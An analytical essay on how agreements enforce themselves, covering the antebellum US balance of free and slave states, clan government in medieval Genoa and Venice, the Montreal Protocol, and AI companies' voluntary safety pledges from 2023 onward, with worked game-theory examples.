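A large enough antislavery majority in Congress could have got around these protections. Weingast's main claim is that an informal rule of keeping the number of free and slave states equal prevented this. Because each state has two senators, neither region could pass a law without votes from the other. Attacks on slavery were bound to fail, so most Northerners saw little point in making them.

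| Year | Free states | Slave states | Latest change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1796 | 8 | 8 | Tennessee joins |
| 1821 | 12 | 12 | Missouri joins, a year after Maine |
| 1848 | 15 | 15 | Wisconsin joins |
| 1850 | 16 | 15 | California joins alone |
| 1859 | 18 | 15 | Minnesota and Oregon have joined |

Mittal, Rakove and Weingast (2010) recount in *The Constitutional Choices of 1787 and Their Consequences* that the first serious crisis began in 1819, when Missouri wanted to join as a slave state and no free state was ready to match it. The House's Northern majority would admit Missouri only if it gradually freed its slaves, but Southern senators blocked this. The compromise of 1820 separated Maine from Massachusetts and admitted it as a free state to balance Missouri. It also divided the remaining western territories between free and slave. The two sides had adapted their bargain to preserve the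 threatened limit on Northern power, and the dividing line made a future breach easy to recognise.

Congress did not pair free and slave states as strictly as Weingast's summary suggests. Ohio joined in 1803, nine years before Louisiana evened the numbers, and slave states were briefly ahead in the 1840s. The dates fit a strict rule less well than a shared expectation that Congress would restore the balance before long.

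That expectation came under strain in 1850, when California entered as a free state without a slave state to match it. The South lost its equal vote in the Senate, although Weingast says that the compromise of that year preserved the balance. The South received only a chance to regain that vote, since settlers in New Mexico and Utah could choose whether to allow slavery. The first condition, a reliable limit on what the national government could do, was now failing.

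Slave states were also becoming harder to create. The bargain was self-undermining in this respect, because the cotton economy grew under its protection and pushed up the price of slaves until using them in the West was no longer profitable. Meanwhile, immigration was increasing the North's population, so the voters who decided national elections became less sympathetic to the South.

In 1854 the Kansas–Nebraska Act let settlers vote on slavery in territories where the compromise of 1820 had prohibited it. Democratic leaders hoped that Kansas would become a slave state and help restore the balance. Many Northerners thought the act broke an agreement that had lasted more than thirty years, and opponents of slavery's expansion founded the Republican Party. The second condition had failed, because the two regions no longer agreed on what counted as a breach. In 1858 an attempt to admit Kansas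 as a slave state, under a constitution drafted at Lecompton, collapsed amid accusations of voter fraud, ending the last realistic chance of adapting the old bargain by adding slave states.

The South stayed in the union for ten years after California's admission, which is hard to explain if the Senate was its only protection. Grossman (2003), in *and six hundred thousand men were dead*, identifies the presidency as another. Every president before 1860 had been a Southerner or had substantial Southern support, so the South could hope for vetoes of laws against slavery. Abraham Lincoln won the 1860 election without carrying any Southern state.

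Lincoln promised to leave slavery alone where it existed but to keep it out of the territories. He may have meant it, but as Weingast points out, he could not commit the next president to the same policy. The South had lost the election and had less chance of winning later ones, just as the stakes were rising. Those changes make a loser fight in the earlier two-party example, and in this case eleven of the fifteen slave states seceded.

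### Why nobody agreed on a new bargain

Politicians had compromised over slavery for seventy years. Grossman objects that the usual account describes how the old compromises broke down without explaining why attempts at a new one failed. One proposal, the Crittenden Compromise of December 1860, offered constitutional protection for slavery in the states that had it and in some of the territories. Republicans would not give up the territories, and many Southerners no longer trusted the North to respect any agreement. The South Carolina politician John C. Calhoun had earlier suggested having two presidents, one from each region, each with a veto. The North had little reason to accept this once it could win elections on its own.

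Grossman's explanation is that slavery had come to matter too much to both sides, compared with the cost of fighting. In his model, the North has won an election and can choose a policy up to an agreed limit. For the limit to hold, the South must prefer it to war, and the North must prefer respecting it to ignoring it.

A hypothetical example shows how such a limit can disappear. Suppose policy runs from 0, the South's preferred policy, to 100, the North's. The North has a 60 per cent chance of winning a war, and the winner imposes its preferred policy, so the South expects an average result of 60. If each side also loses the equivalent of 15 points of policy by fighting, the South will accept any limit up to 75.

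The North could ignore the limit and go straight to 100. If the South then fought and won, it could undo only part of the change, because freed people would be difficult to enslave again. Suppose the South could bring policy back only to 50. The North would then expect 0.6 × 100 + 0.4 × 50 = 80, minus 15 for the war, which leaves 65, so it would keep to any limit of at least 65. Limits between 65 and 75 are acceptable to both sides.

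If slavery mattered three times as much to each side and the losses from war stayed the same, those losses would be equivalent to only 5 points of policy. The South would reject any limit above 65, and the North would break any limit below 75, so no compromise could last. This result depends on some changes being hard to reverse. If a Southern victory could bring policy all the way back to 0, limits between 55 and 65 would still work.

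Grossman also assumes that both sides knew how destructive a war would be. The war killed about 600,000 men, and few politicians probably expected this in 1861. If they had, his reasoning suggests they would have been more willing to settle. He mentions private information about the consequences of fighting as another possible cause of war, but leaves it out of his model.

Weingast and his co-authors have described the war in different ways. In his summary of the project, Weingast calls it a failure of American democracy, while Mittal and colleagues write that it was not "a constitutional failure per se" and attribute it to two incompatible ideas of what the union was for. The difference affects how one judges the theory, because a better way of protecting the minority might have saved the union if both regions wanted it on some terms, but no version of the balance could have lasted if they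 wanted incompatible things.

A veto for a powerful minority is also hard to defend on democratic grounds. Rodriguez and Weingast (2025) acknowledge in *Constitutional Stability and the Role of Countermajoritarian Rules* that critics have long called rules that constrain majorities anti-democratic. Weingast's answer is that every successful constitution has to reassure groups strong enough to wreck it. Before 1861 that meant reassuring slaveholders with a veto, which kept them in the union but also blocked peaceful national action against slavery.

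Mittal and Weingast (2013), in *Self-Enforcing Constitutions*, conclude that American democracy was self-enforcing by about 1800 except on slavery, and that it became so again after the Civil War, though only for white men. They count the Compromise of 1877 among the later successes because it resolved another crisis between North and South. The compromise also ended serious federal efforts to protect Black Southerners' right to vote, and Southern states later took that right from most of them.

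## City government in medieval Genoa and Venice

The American bargain over slavery protected a cotton economy that later helped to destroy the bargain. *A Theory of Endogenous Institutional Change* (Greif and Laitin, 2004) explains this kind of decline by comparing the Italian ports of Genoa and Venice. By about 1100 each city had a government that its strongest families supported out of self-interest, with no outside power to compel them. Venice's government lasted, but Genoa's collapsed into civil war in 1164, and a second system, introduced there in 1194, failed in 1339.

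### Two clans and their consuls

Soon after 1096, the Genoese founded their commune, a sworn association whose members elected consuls for limited terms. *Building a State*, a chapter of Greif's 2006 book, describes the two most important clans, the Manecianos and the Carmadinos. Together they could profit from piracy or win trading privileges from foreign rulers, who granted ports, lower customs duties and legal rights to cities whose navies they feared or needed. But either clan might try to seize the city and keep all the income.

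Greif describes the peace between Genoa's rival clans as mutual deterrence. Each clan refrained from attacking the other because the other was armed, war was expensive and an attack would end their joint raids. An attack was also impossible to miss, and its victim had every reason to resist.

It also made the clans wary of enriching the city. Each new privilege made control of Genoa more valuable. Rulers granted privileges to stop raids, so each one also left the clans with one fewer port to raid and less to lose by fighting each other. Each clan then needed more armed followers to deter the other. A privilege that earned a clan 10 lire a year would not be worth having if the clan had to spend 12 more a year on followers.

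Greif's best evidence is a comparison with Pisa, which had at most 60 per cent of Genoa's population. By 1154 Pisa held privileges from Byzantium to Spain, while the Genoese commune had none on record in Byzantium, Egypt, Sicily or North Africa. A single clan, the Visconti, dominated Pisa and didn't have to worry about strengthening a rival.

The lists of Genoese consuls also fit Greif's account. Both clans held office between 1102 and 1105, around the time Genoa won privileges in the Crusader states. The Manecianos took control of the holdings there, later refused to pay the city for them, and practically abandoned the consulate after 1122. The Carmadinos then dominated the consulate and looked for privileges in the West. During the Second Crusade they sent the fleet to Spain, although trade with the East was more lucrative. The lists show who held office but not why, so Greif had to infer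 the clans' motives.

### The emperor comes and goes

In 1154 the German emperor Frederick Barbarossa crossed the Alps with a large army to regain control of northern Italy. A clan that seized Genoa would have had to face him alone, so each clan had less to gain from seizing the city. Members of both clans served together as consuls for the first time in forty-nine years. By 1162 Genoa had privileges in all the main trading centres of the Mediterranean. In the best of the next nine years its long-distance trade was fourteen times the level of 1155, though this estimate depends on the register of a single notary.

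In 1164 the Genoese prepared a fleet for the emperor's conquest of Sicily, but he had a civil war in Germany to deal with and never came. The clans went to war with each other that year.

Genoa's clans had lived in peace before 1154 without any threat from the emperor, but the city had become much richer since then. The clans had been building walled enclaves with towers since at least 1143. They could hardly return to piracy, because a clan that proposed giving up privileges would have driven ordinary Genoese, who benefited from trade, to its rival's side. Giving the stronger clan a larger share of the income would not easily have secured peace either, since it could spend that share on more soldiers. The clans fought from 1164 to 1169 and again from 1189 to 1194, and a chronicler complained that one rarely saw a citizen walking in the city without armour.

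### An outsider with just enough soldiers

In 1194 a new emperor, Henry VI, demanded Genoese ships for his own attack on Sicily. He offered Genoa privileges there, but would give them to Pisa if Genoa refused. The Carmadinos withdrew from the commune and threatened to set up a rival one. The emperor's agent then proposed that a podestà (the word means "power") govern the city, and the Manecianos, who controlled the consulate, agreed. When the first podestà died during the campaign, the Genoese appointed another without consulting the emperor. He threatened to treat Genoa as a rebellious city, but they kept the office.

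A podestà came from outside Genoa and usually served for one year as military leader, judge and administrator. Historians have disagreed about how he kept the peace. Vito Vitale thought the podestà was merely an administrator and that the clans stayed peaceful because they gained from cooperating. Jacques Heers stressed the podestà's soldiers. Greif objects that the gains from cooperation had not prevented war under the consuls, and that a man strong enough to subdue the clans could have made himself dictator, which no podestà tried to do. On Greif's account, the podestà had enough soldiers to tip a fight between the clans but too few to win one alone.

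Some invented numbers show how this could work. Each clan's share of the city's future income is worth 400 lire, and a clan that ruled alone would have all 800. Fighting costs each participant 20 lire. One clan is temporarily stronger and would win a war 60 per cent of the time. Without a podestà, attacking is worth 0.6 × 800 − 20 = 460 lire to that clan, more than the 400 it has under peace, so it attacks. If the podestà helps the other side, the attacker's chance of winning falls to 40 per cent and attacking is worth only 0.4 × 800 − 20 = 300 lire, so the clan keeps the peace.

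The podestà receives a wage of 100 at the end of his term, but only if no clan has taken over, because a clan in sole control would have no reason to pay him. An attacking clan might promise him a bribe to change sides, but once it had won, it would pay him only enough to stop him from turning on it. If he did turn on it, he would have a one-in-ten chance of winning, and ruling the city would be worth 250 to him, so the most he can expect from changing sides is 0.1 × 250 − 20 = 5.

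| Who decides | Value of fighting | Value of the alternative |
|---|---|---|
| The podestà, if the attacked clan resists | 0.6 × 100 − 20 = 40 | 5 (changing sides) |
| The attacked clan, expecting his help | 0.6 × 400 − 20 = 220 | 0 (giving in) |
| The stronger clan, expecting to face both | 0.4 × 800 − 20 = 300 | 400 (keeping the peace) |

The podestà helps a clan that resists, because 40 is more than 5. If the clan gave in, he would have little hope of saving his wage and would take the 5 instead. The attacked clan knows this and resists. The stronger clan expects to face both the other clan and the podestà, so it doesn't attack.

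If the podestà had enough soldiers to beat a clan half the time, the attacker would have to pay him 0.5 × 250 − 20 = 105. That is more than his wage, so he would side with the attacker. But if he had too few soldiers to affect the outcome, the stronger clan would attack anyway.

A clan could also have won over the podestà through marriage or a business partnership, so Genoa barred him and his close relatives from marrying, buying property, trading or socialising in the city. A council drawn from different districts chose him, and he moved his residence from one quarter to another until the city built him a house. At the end of his term he waited fifteen days while auditors examined his conduct and fined him for any breach of the rules. He then had to leave and stay away for several years. Other cities hired podestàs too, so a good reputation could win him his next post. Genoa in turn had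 to pay what it promised if it wanted good candidates in future.

Genoese trade grew by at least 6 per cent a year between 1191 and 1214, compared with 3 per cent over the previous thirty years. By 1314 it was more than forty-six times its level in 1160. These figures also come from the few notaries' registers that survive, but the growth is large enough to leave little doubt that the city prospered.

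### Peace without disarmament

The podestà stopped the clans from fighting but gave them no reason to stop preparing to fight. He would lose his wage if one clan took over, so he had a reason to keep either from becoming much weaker than the other, but he gained nothing by disarming both. Each clan still had a reason to arm, because it would be in danger if it fell behind and might get a chance to take control if it got ahead.

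In the example, the stronger clan attacks once its chance of winning exceeds 52.5 per cent. As both clans recruit more followers, the same company of outside soldiers makes less difference, and the stronger clan's chance of winning moves back towards 60 per cent. The podestà is also harder to keep loyal in a richer city. If ruling the city were worth more than 600 to him and his wage stayed at 100, he would do better to side with the attacker.

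Genoa's clans kept fortifying their houses, acquiring clients and teaching their members to take revenge. Feuds became so violent that enemies killed one another in churches, and clans asked the pope for permission to build their own churches. Families also joined to form *alberghi*, artificial clans whose members took a common surname. By the fifteenth century, about thirty *alberghi* dominated the city. Meanwhile, the *popolo*, the people outside the nobility, had grown rich from trade and formed their own armed factions.

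Greif also points out that one notary wrote 88 per cent of his overseas contracts in public places between 1155 and 1164, while another wrote 90 per cent of his in private places in 1186. Both registers predate the first podestà, so the distrust they show existed before he took office.

In 1311 Genoa submitted to the king of Germany, hoping a strong ruler could restore order. After 1339 the podestà could no longer keep the peace, and the city had thirty-nine revolts and civil wars in the next two hundred years.

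### How Venice weakened its clans

Venice began in much the same way. For centuries its clans fought over the office of doge, who was originally a Byzantine official and later an elected monarch. In the eleventh century, the decline of Byzantine and Muslim naval power opened new opportunities for trade, and the Venetians gradually changed the rules.

From 1032 the Venetians made the doge share his authority with councils, and in 1172 they barred him from ever acting against his councillors' advice. To choose a new doge, the Great Council of nobles drew thirty names by lot. Nine more rounds of lots and selections followed before a candidate went to the city's assembly for approval. No committee could include two members of the same family, and nobody could vote on a relative. The city had many other offices with short terms, so members of many clans got to hold office. Committees checked officials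 for unlawful gains.

A clan with many armed followers could do little to influence a lottery. Venice also divided the income from its overseas possessions among all the important clans, so each had something to lose if another seized power. According to Greif and Laitin, each clan expected all the others to unite against any that tried. In Genoa, a clan that tried to seize power expected resistance from one rival and a hired outsider, and could hope to overcome them with more soldiers. Venetian clans had little to gain by building towers or acquiring clients. Because they had fewer clients, ordinary Venetians also had fewer opportunities to form armed factions.

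### Why compliance can last and then stop

Economists usually treat the conditions around an institution as fixed while they work out how people will behave. Greif and Laitin call these fixed conditions parameters and the behaviour a variable. They use a third term, quasi-parameters, for conditions such as wealth, military strength and loyalty to one's clan. The clans of Genoa took these as given in any one year, but peace and preparation for war changed them over the decades.

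A self-reinforcing institution changes its quasi-parameters in ways that widen the range of conditions under which parties are better off complying, while a self-undermining one narrows that range. Behaviour can look the same under both for a long time.

Suppose that two clans each earn C = 10 a year in peace and R = 4 in war, and that a surprise attack brings T = 15 for a year, followed by war. The repeated-game threshold for the discount factor, (T − C) / (T − R), is then 5/11, or about 0.45. In a city like Genoa, T rises by 4 with each decade of peace. Peace also increases trade, but the clans spend the extra income on soldiers, so C stays at 10. In a city like Venice, the clans don't need to arm, and C rises by 2 each decade. The other clans would recover most of what an attacker took, so T is never more than 5 above C. The actual discount factor is 0.8 in both cities.

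| Decade | T in Genoa | Discount factor needed in Genoa | C in Venice | Discount factor needed in Venice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15 | 0.45 | 10 | 0.45 |
| 2 | 19 | 0.60 | 12 | 0.38 |
| 3 | 23 | 0.68 | 14 | 0.33 |
| 4 | 27 | 0.74 | 16 | 0.29 |
| 5 | 31 | 0.78 | 18 | 0.26 |
| 6 | 35 | 0.81 | 20 | 0.24 |

Both cities stay at peace for fifty years. In the sixth decade, Genoa's threshold rises above 0.8 and war breaks out. This happens although the clans are no less patient than before and the threshold rises less in that decade than it did in the second.

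A crisis could end the peace sooner. Suppose an epidemic makes everyone less sure of the future and lowers the discount factor to 0.7. The peace would survive this in the third decade but not in the fourth. A chronicler would probably blame the epidemic, even though the peace would have survived it ten years earlier. Greif and Laitin explain the war of 1164 in a similar way. The emperor's absence set it off, but the clans had kept the peace without him before they became rich and heavily armed.

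The example assumes that the clans decide each year as if that year's payoffs would continue forever. If they knew when peace would no longer be in their interest, peace would unravel from that date back to the start, as cooperation does in a game with a known last round. Greif and Laitin therefore expect gradual decline mainly where people don't recognise it or can't do much about it.

They give three reasons why people keep to old behaviour while conditions change. A clan can't observe everything that matters, such as how patient its rival is, so it relies on the rival's past behaviour. People also have limited attention and seldom reconsider habits that seem to work. And someone who does notice a change may still expect everyone else to carry on as usual, which often makes carrying on his best choice too. Anyone who sees that an attack has become worthwhile also has a good reason not to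 say so. As a result, people discover suddenly that the institution has been gradually weakening.

Their second pair of cases concerns the social divisions that shape how people vote. In Nigeria after independence in 1960, parties mostly represented the largest ethnic group in each of three regions. The federal government later shared oil money among the states, so smaller groups could gain by proving they were distinct and deserved their own state. By 1999 there were thirty-six states, and ethnic voting had reinforced itself. In Estonia after 1991, the main division was between Estonians and Russian-speakers, most of whom could not vote in national elections. But Russian-speakers respected Estonian language and culture, and learning the language gave them access to politics and to European institutions. Greif and Laitin expected that enough young people would assimilate to weaken this division,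 and that one based on class might replace it.

### Hindsight, and other accounts of Venice

Anyone who knows that Genoa's government collapsed can search its history for something that changed and call it a quasi-parameter. If the government had survived, the same towers might have counted as proof of a stable balance. Greif and Laitin say that what counts as a quasi-parameter depends on observation, not a fixed rule. They also admit that their models will keep a "tautological residue" until someone tests them on evidence not used to build them.

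They suggest one such test. If Venice's rules weakened clan loyalty, marriages between clans should have become more common there than in Genoa. They had not yet carried out the test, but this prediction could be wrong, as could their forecast about Estonia. Greif and Kingston likewise defend the general approach by arguing that it yields refutable predictions about which institutions can exist in a given situation.

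This answers part of the objection. A Genoese observer in 1250 could have seen that the clans were still arming and that the podestà had no reason to stop them, so he could have predicted the direction of change but not the date of the collapse. The podestà's office lasted about 145 years, far longer than most democratic constitutions, and an observer who predicted in 1250 that it would fail would have seemed wrong for the rest of his life. Greif and Laitin also concede that they haven't worked out which features make an institution reinforce or undermine itself.

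It can also be hard to say when an institution has ended. According to *Institutions, Organizations, and Interests*, institutional change in Greif's framework is constant by definition, because the framework counts rules, norms, beliefs and organisations all as parts of an institution. The Genoese added a council to assist the podestà after 1196 and codified the city's laws in 1229. Greif treats these changes as refinements of one system, but someone who called them new institutions would give the system a shorter lifespan.

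Venice's success may also have had other causes. Yadira González de Lara, in the volume edited by Schofield and Caballero, attributes the city's growth between 1050 and 1350 to the protection of investors, who had to entrust their money to merchants sailing overseas. Courts and regulators stopped merchants from cheating investors, and limited government gave officials a reason to protect investors rather than rob them. Her account is compatible with Greif and Laitin's, because courts could hardly have protected investors during a war between clans. But it makes the lottery for doge a smaller part of the explanation. If good courts made Venice rich, and its wealth gave the clans more to share, then the courts also helped keep the peace.

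A more serious difficulty is that Venice may have had an easier start. Greif and Laitin think it probably began with less inequality of wealth and military power among its clans, and with a series of able leaders. The clans may have accepted rules that weakened them because none was strong enough to expect to do better without such rules. In that case, the same rules might have failed in Genoa.

In 1528 Andrea Doria established an aristocratic republic like the Venetian one, and Genoa at last had lasting political stability. This supports the view that the rules mattered, but by then Genoa could not recover its old commercial power. Greif suggests that this may be why the republic survived, presumably because the clans had less to fight over. Joos de ter Beerst (2009), in *Crisis of Contracts for Merchants in Crisis*, dates a second long expansion of the Genoese economy from the sixteenth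 century to the middle of the seventeenth. If that is right, the republic stayed stable even as the clans again had more to fight over, although the podestà had also kept order through decades of growth before his office failed.

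## The Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer

The clans of Genoa shared a city and could hardly ignore its government, but a sovereign state can decline to sign a treaty or withdraw from one, and no court can stop it. A treaty therefore has to meet the participation condition as well as the compliance condition, and participation is often harder to secure.

States agreed the Montreal Protocol in 1987 to protect the ozone layer, which shields people from the ultraviolet radiation that causes skin cancer. Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), chemicals used in refrigerators, air conditioners and foams, were destroying it. A state that gave up CFCs bore the whole cost of doing so, but every state shared the benefit, including those that went on using them. Even so, nearly every state joined. The original text, published by Britain's foreign ministry (FCDO 1990), limited each producing state to half its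 1986 output, and later revisions ended almost all production.

### Why only a few states should cooperate

The economist Scott Barrett studied which treaties can last when any state may stay out. In *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements* (1994), he defined a treaty as stable if no member gains by leaving and no outsider gains by joining. He developed this theory in his 2003 book *Environment and Statecraft*.

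Ruhr-Universität Bochum's *Coordination vs. Voluntarism and Enforcement in Sustaining International Environmental Cooperation* (2021), a set of lecture slides on a later article by Barrett, describes a simple version. Each state first decides whether to join. The members then decide together whether to cut their emissions, and the outsiders decide separately.

Suppose there are 100 identical states. When one state cuts its emissions, every state, itself included, gains 1, but the state that cuts also loses 2.5. A state that cuts alone has a net loss of 1.5, so without a treaty nobody cuts. If all 100 cut, each has a net gain of 97.5.

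Only three states will cooperate. Each of them gains 3 − 2.5 = 0.5, while the 97 outsiders gain 3 each. Members stay because if one left, the other two would lose 0.5 each by continuing, so they would stop and the one that left would get nothing. An outsider has no reason to join, since it would gain 1.5 as a fourth member instead of 3. A treaty with 50 members would shrink, because any of them could leave and gain 49 instead of 47.5 while the others carried on.

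Now let the cost be 90.5. The members need at least 91 states to come out ahead, so 91 cooperate.

| Cost to a state that cuts | Members | Gain to each member | Gain to each outsider | Gain to each state if all cut |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 | 3 | 0.5 | 3 | 97.5 |
| 90.5 | 91 | 0.5 | 91 | 9.5 |

A state stays in only if its departure would make the others stop cooperating, and they stop only if they were barely breaking even. Participation is therefore wide when full cooperation would bring each state a gain of just 9.5, but narrow when the gain would be 97.5. In the second case the treaty still produces 91 per cent of the possible gains, but nearly all of them go to the nine states outside it.

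The result also holds when states can choose how much to cut, instead of having to cut everything or nothing. A chapter published by FAO, the UN's food and agriculture agency, works through Barrett's model with ten such states. Again only three sign, and they raise the world's total gain from 38,000 to 57,200, out of a possible 200,000. Barrett also tried a repeated game in which states can punish free riders, but only when they wouldn't rather forgive them. Treaties among many states achieved little there too.

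Karp (2018) is less pessimistic. The theory predicts how many states will sign a small treaty but not which ones, and each would rather stay out. In Karp's model, countries can review and reject earlier agreements. Not knowing which of them would end up in a small treaty gives them a reason to keep working towards a large one, even without sanctions or payments, but the negotiators at Montreal didn't rely on this incentive.

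### A ban on trade with outsiders

The Protocol banned parties from trading ozone-depleting chemicals, and products containing them, with non-parties. Suppose that, in the first example, every state loses 0.05 for each state it can't trade with. Members can't trade with outsiders, but outsiders can trade with one another.

| Other states that have joined | Gain from joining | Gain from staying out |
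|---|---|---|
| 0 | −6.45 | 0 |
| 30 | 25.05 | 28.50 |
| 65 | 61.80 | 61.75 |
| 99 | 97.50 | 94.05 |

The prisoner's dilemma has become a coordination game with a tipping point at 65 other members. With fewer, the treaty unravels, and with more, each new member makes membership more attractive to the rest. Inside Climate News' *Why the Paris Climate Agreement Might be Doomed to Fail* explains that the refrigerant market open to countries outside the treaty shrank as more countries joined.

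A weak ban would leave the dilemma in place. If each trading partner were worth only 0.01, a lone outsider would lose 0.99 in trade but save 1.5 by not cutting its emissions.

Members must also be willing to impose the ban, since it stops their own trade as well. Barrett (2008), in *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement*, argues that leakage, the movement of production to countries without limits, gave them a reason to do so. If a member closes its CFC factories and then imports refrigerators full of CFCs, it has lost the industry and done little for the ozone layer. The Protocol therefore limited each party's consumption, defined as production plus imports minus exports, as well as its production. According to Barrett, the threat was enough and the parties never had to carry it out. They had also considered banning goods made with CFCs but not containing them, such as electronics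 cleaned with CFCs, but experts judged this not feasible.

The 1997 Kyoto Protocol on greenhouse gases had much weaker penalties. A country that emitted 100 tonnes too much in one period was supposed to cut an extra 130 tonnes in the next. But the country could demand a generous limit for the next period before agreeing to it, or miss its target again. Barrett points out that the country had to impose the punishment on itself. In 2005 Canada's emissions were about 30 per cent above its Kyoto target, and its government had given up trying to meet it.

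### Waiting until enough states have joined

A trade ban makes it possible for full membership to be an equilibrium, but no state joining remains an equilibrium too. In the example, a state gains from joining only if more than half of the other states join, however valuable trade is, because members lose their trade with non-members. A state with no idea what the others will do is therefore safer staying out.

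A threshold for entry into force solves this problem. Suppose the treaty takes effect only once 66 states have ratified it. A state then never does worse by ratifying. If fewer than 65 others ratify, it loses nothing by ratifying, because the treaty imposes neither cuts nor a ban. If exactly 65 others do, its ratification brings the treaty into force, and the state gains 61.8 instead of nothing. If more than 65 do, the state does better by joining than by staying out.

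A threshold would be less useful without a trade ban. The 100 states might agree that the treaty will lapse unless everyone joins. But if 99 joined, each of them could gain 96.5 by keeping the treaty anyway, so the last state wouldn't believe the threat. With a ban, members stay because they would lose trade by leaving, and the threshold only has to get membership past the tipping point.

To take effect, the Montreal Protocol needed ratification by states that accounted for at least two-thirds of the world's 1986 consumption of the controlled chemicals. It came into force on 1 January 1989. Counting consumption rather than states was sensible, because a trade ban imposed by many tiny markets would have put little pressure on states outside the treaty.

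In *Coercive Trade Agreements for Supplying Global Public Goods*, Barrett and Dannenberg (2019) tested this kind of design in a laboratory. Groups of players voted on whether to make trade conditional on contributing to a public good. In some groups one vote was enough to link the two, while others needed a majority set by the tipping point. The majority rule made groups less likely to try linking, but those that tried were more likely to coordinate, and players earned more overall. The difference was greatest when trade was worth little compared with the public good. Governments negotiating over an industry also have to decide whether it is safe to go first, though they may behave differently from players in a laboratory.

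### Paying poorer states to join

Real states aren't identical. Suppose one of the 100 would have to pay 10 to cut its emissions, perhaps because it is poor and about to build its first refrigerator factories. Even if all the others have joined, it gains 90 by joining and 94.05 by staying out. Any payment above 4.05 would bring it in. The other 99 members would each have to contribute about 0.04, and each would gain 1.05 from the cut and the restored trade.

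The Protocol gave poorer countries more time to comply, and from 1990 a Multilateral Fund covered their compliance costs. Rich countries had contributed $2.27 billion to the fund by July 2007.

But each donor would rather the others paid. Barrett (2000) argues in *International Cooperation and the International Commons* that the payments shifted the free-rider problem to the donors' contributions. Rich countries had already found a way to hold one another to their own cuts, and now they had to hold one another to their contributions too. On this view, payments work only if something else makes the donors cooperate.

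### Would states have cut anyway?

Some scholars think protecting the ozone layer was never much of a dilemma. If each state in the example gained 3 from its own cut, at a cost of 2.5, it would make the cut whatever the others did. A treaty among such states would record what they were going to do anyway.

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein opens his article *Of Montreal and Kyoto* with Ronald Reagan welcoming the Senate's unanimous approval of the Montreal Protocol, and George W. Bush opposing the Kyoto Protocol because he thought it would seriously harm the American economy. Drawing on Sunstein, *On the preconditions for large-scale collective action* notes that CFCs had reasonable substitutes, that most countries expected the benefits of action to exceed the costs, and that some influential states had reason to act even alone.

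Barrett accepts much of this. In his 2008 article he calls the starting conditions "unusually favourable", because the damage was large, replacing CFCs was fairly cheap, and the companies that made them were best placed to sell the replacements. But he thinks the problem looks easy only in hindsight. The political scientist Elizabeth DeSombre likewise notes that when negotiations began, governments were unsure how much harm there was or how much it would cost to prevent.

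The United States ratified the Montreal Protocol but not the Kyoto Protocol. Montreal was cheaper and also had a trade ban, which Kyoto lacked, so these choices don't establish whether the cost or the ban made the difference. Nobody imposed the ban, but that doesn't settle the question either, because an effective threat would also go unused.

Ratification dates are more informative. *Estimating strategic models of international treaty formation*, by the economist Ulrich Wagner, models governments that decide in each period whether to join, and whose net benefit from joining grows over time. Barrett and Dannenberg report that Wagner found early ratifications led other countries to join because of the trade restrictions. If countries were only following their own costs and benefits, one country's ratification shouldn't have affected another's, and if they were free riding, it might have delayed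 the other's. The finding supports the tipping-point theory as an account of who joined and when, though it doesn't show how much CFC production would have continued without the treaty.

The treaty was also partly responsible for cheap substitutes, because it created a market for them by closing the market for CFCs. The cost of complying was thus a quasi-parameter, and its fall strengthened the treaty. In the example, once the cost falls below 1, each state will cut its emissions even if the treaty collapses.

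The rival explanation, national benefits, probably accounts for the early cuts by the rich countries that used most CFCs. It explains less well why membership then became nearly universal, since poorer countries had to give up an industry they were only beginning to build. Without those countries, production could have moved instead of ending.

### The CFC-11 emissions

All countries had agreed to stop producing CFC-11, a gas used to make insulating foam, by 2010, except for uses that don't release it into the air. In 2018 scientists reported that emissions had been rising for several years. *Quantifying contributions of chlorofluorocarbon banks to emissions* notes that countries were reporting almost no production at the time.

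Rising CFC emissions don't prove a breach, because old refrigerators and foams still leak CFCs that factories made legally decades ago. *Bayesian modeling of HFC production pipeline suggests growth in unreported CFC by-product* explains that factories are also still allowed to make CFCs as raw material for other chemicals. The parties were in much the same position as a merchant in Fustat who couldn't tell whether an agent was dishonest or unlucky.

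But they had better evidence, because air crosses borders and scientists can measure it without entering a factory. According to *A renewed rise in global HCFC-141b emissions between 2017–2021*, eastern China accounted for about 60 per cent of the rise in CFC-11 emissions between 2012 and 2017. Emissions of carbon tetrachloride and CFC-12 were also high there. Factories can leak both chemicals while making CFC-11, so someone in the region was probably producing CFC-11 as well as using it.

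Illegal CFC production went undetected for about six years. A delay that long could ruin many agreements, but CFCs do their damage slowly and stay in the air for decades or centuries. A few years of illegal production delays the ozone layer's recovery. A later response is still useful, although it can't remove the gas already released.

The Chinese government responded by inspecting foam manufacturers. The response didn't involve the trade ban. China was a member, and the likely culprits were businesses inside it, which would feel the threat of a whole country's exclusion only indirectly. Later measurements showed global CFC-11 emissions falling in 2018 and 2019, with much of the fall in eastern China. The timing suggests that exposure worked, but air samples can't show whether the producers stopped because they feared inspectors, lost customers or ran out of a cheap supply.

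Other emissions have continued. *CCl4 emissions in eastern China during 2021–2022* used about 12,000 air samples from two sites to estimate that the region was still releasing some 7,600 tonnes of carbon tetrachloride a year. By 2010, countries had phased out the uses that release it, but they still allow factories to use it as a raw material. The study identified kinds of industry that might be responsible, such as chemical and machinery manufacturing, but someone would still have to visit a particular factory to find out whether it had broken the rules.

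## AI companies' safety pledges from 2023 to 2026

AI companies have no way to check on one another that compares to the air samples that exposed illegal CFC production, so they mostly know only what their rivals choose to publish. Even so, the leading companies have made public safety promises since 2023, nearly all of them voluntary. By 2026 some of these promises had become expensive to keep, and Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, had rewritten its most demanding one.

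### Promises to the White House and at Seoul

In July 2023 seven companies, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, promised the White House that they would test their models for dangerous abilities before release, protect the models from theft and share information about risks. Apple joined a year later, according to the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces New AI Actions and Receives Additional Major Voluntary Commitment* (2024). The companies won goodwill in Washington, largely by promising things they already did in some form.

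At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies made a promise that could restrict them much more. Each would publish the level of risk it considered intolerable, and would not develop or deploy a model at all if it couldn't keep the risk below that level. But each company set its own level and judged for itself whether a model had reached it, so it could avoid a breach by raising the level.

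### Why Anthropic dropped its promise to pause

Anthropic had made a similar promise in September 2023, in its Responsible Scaling Policy. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) still described this as "a public commitment not to train or deploy models" that could cause a catastrophe unless adequate safeguards were in place. The promise applied whatever rivals did, but Anthropic could revise the policy and had warned that it might if other developers weren't keeping similar promises.

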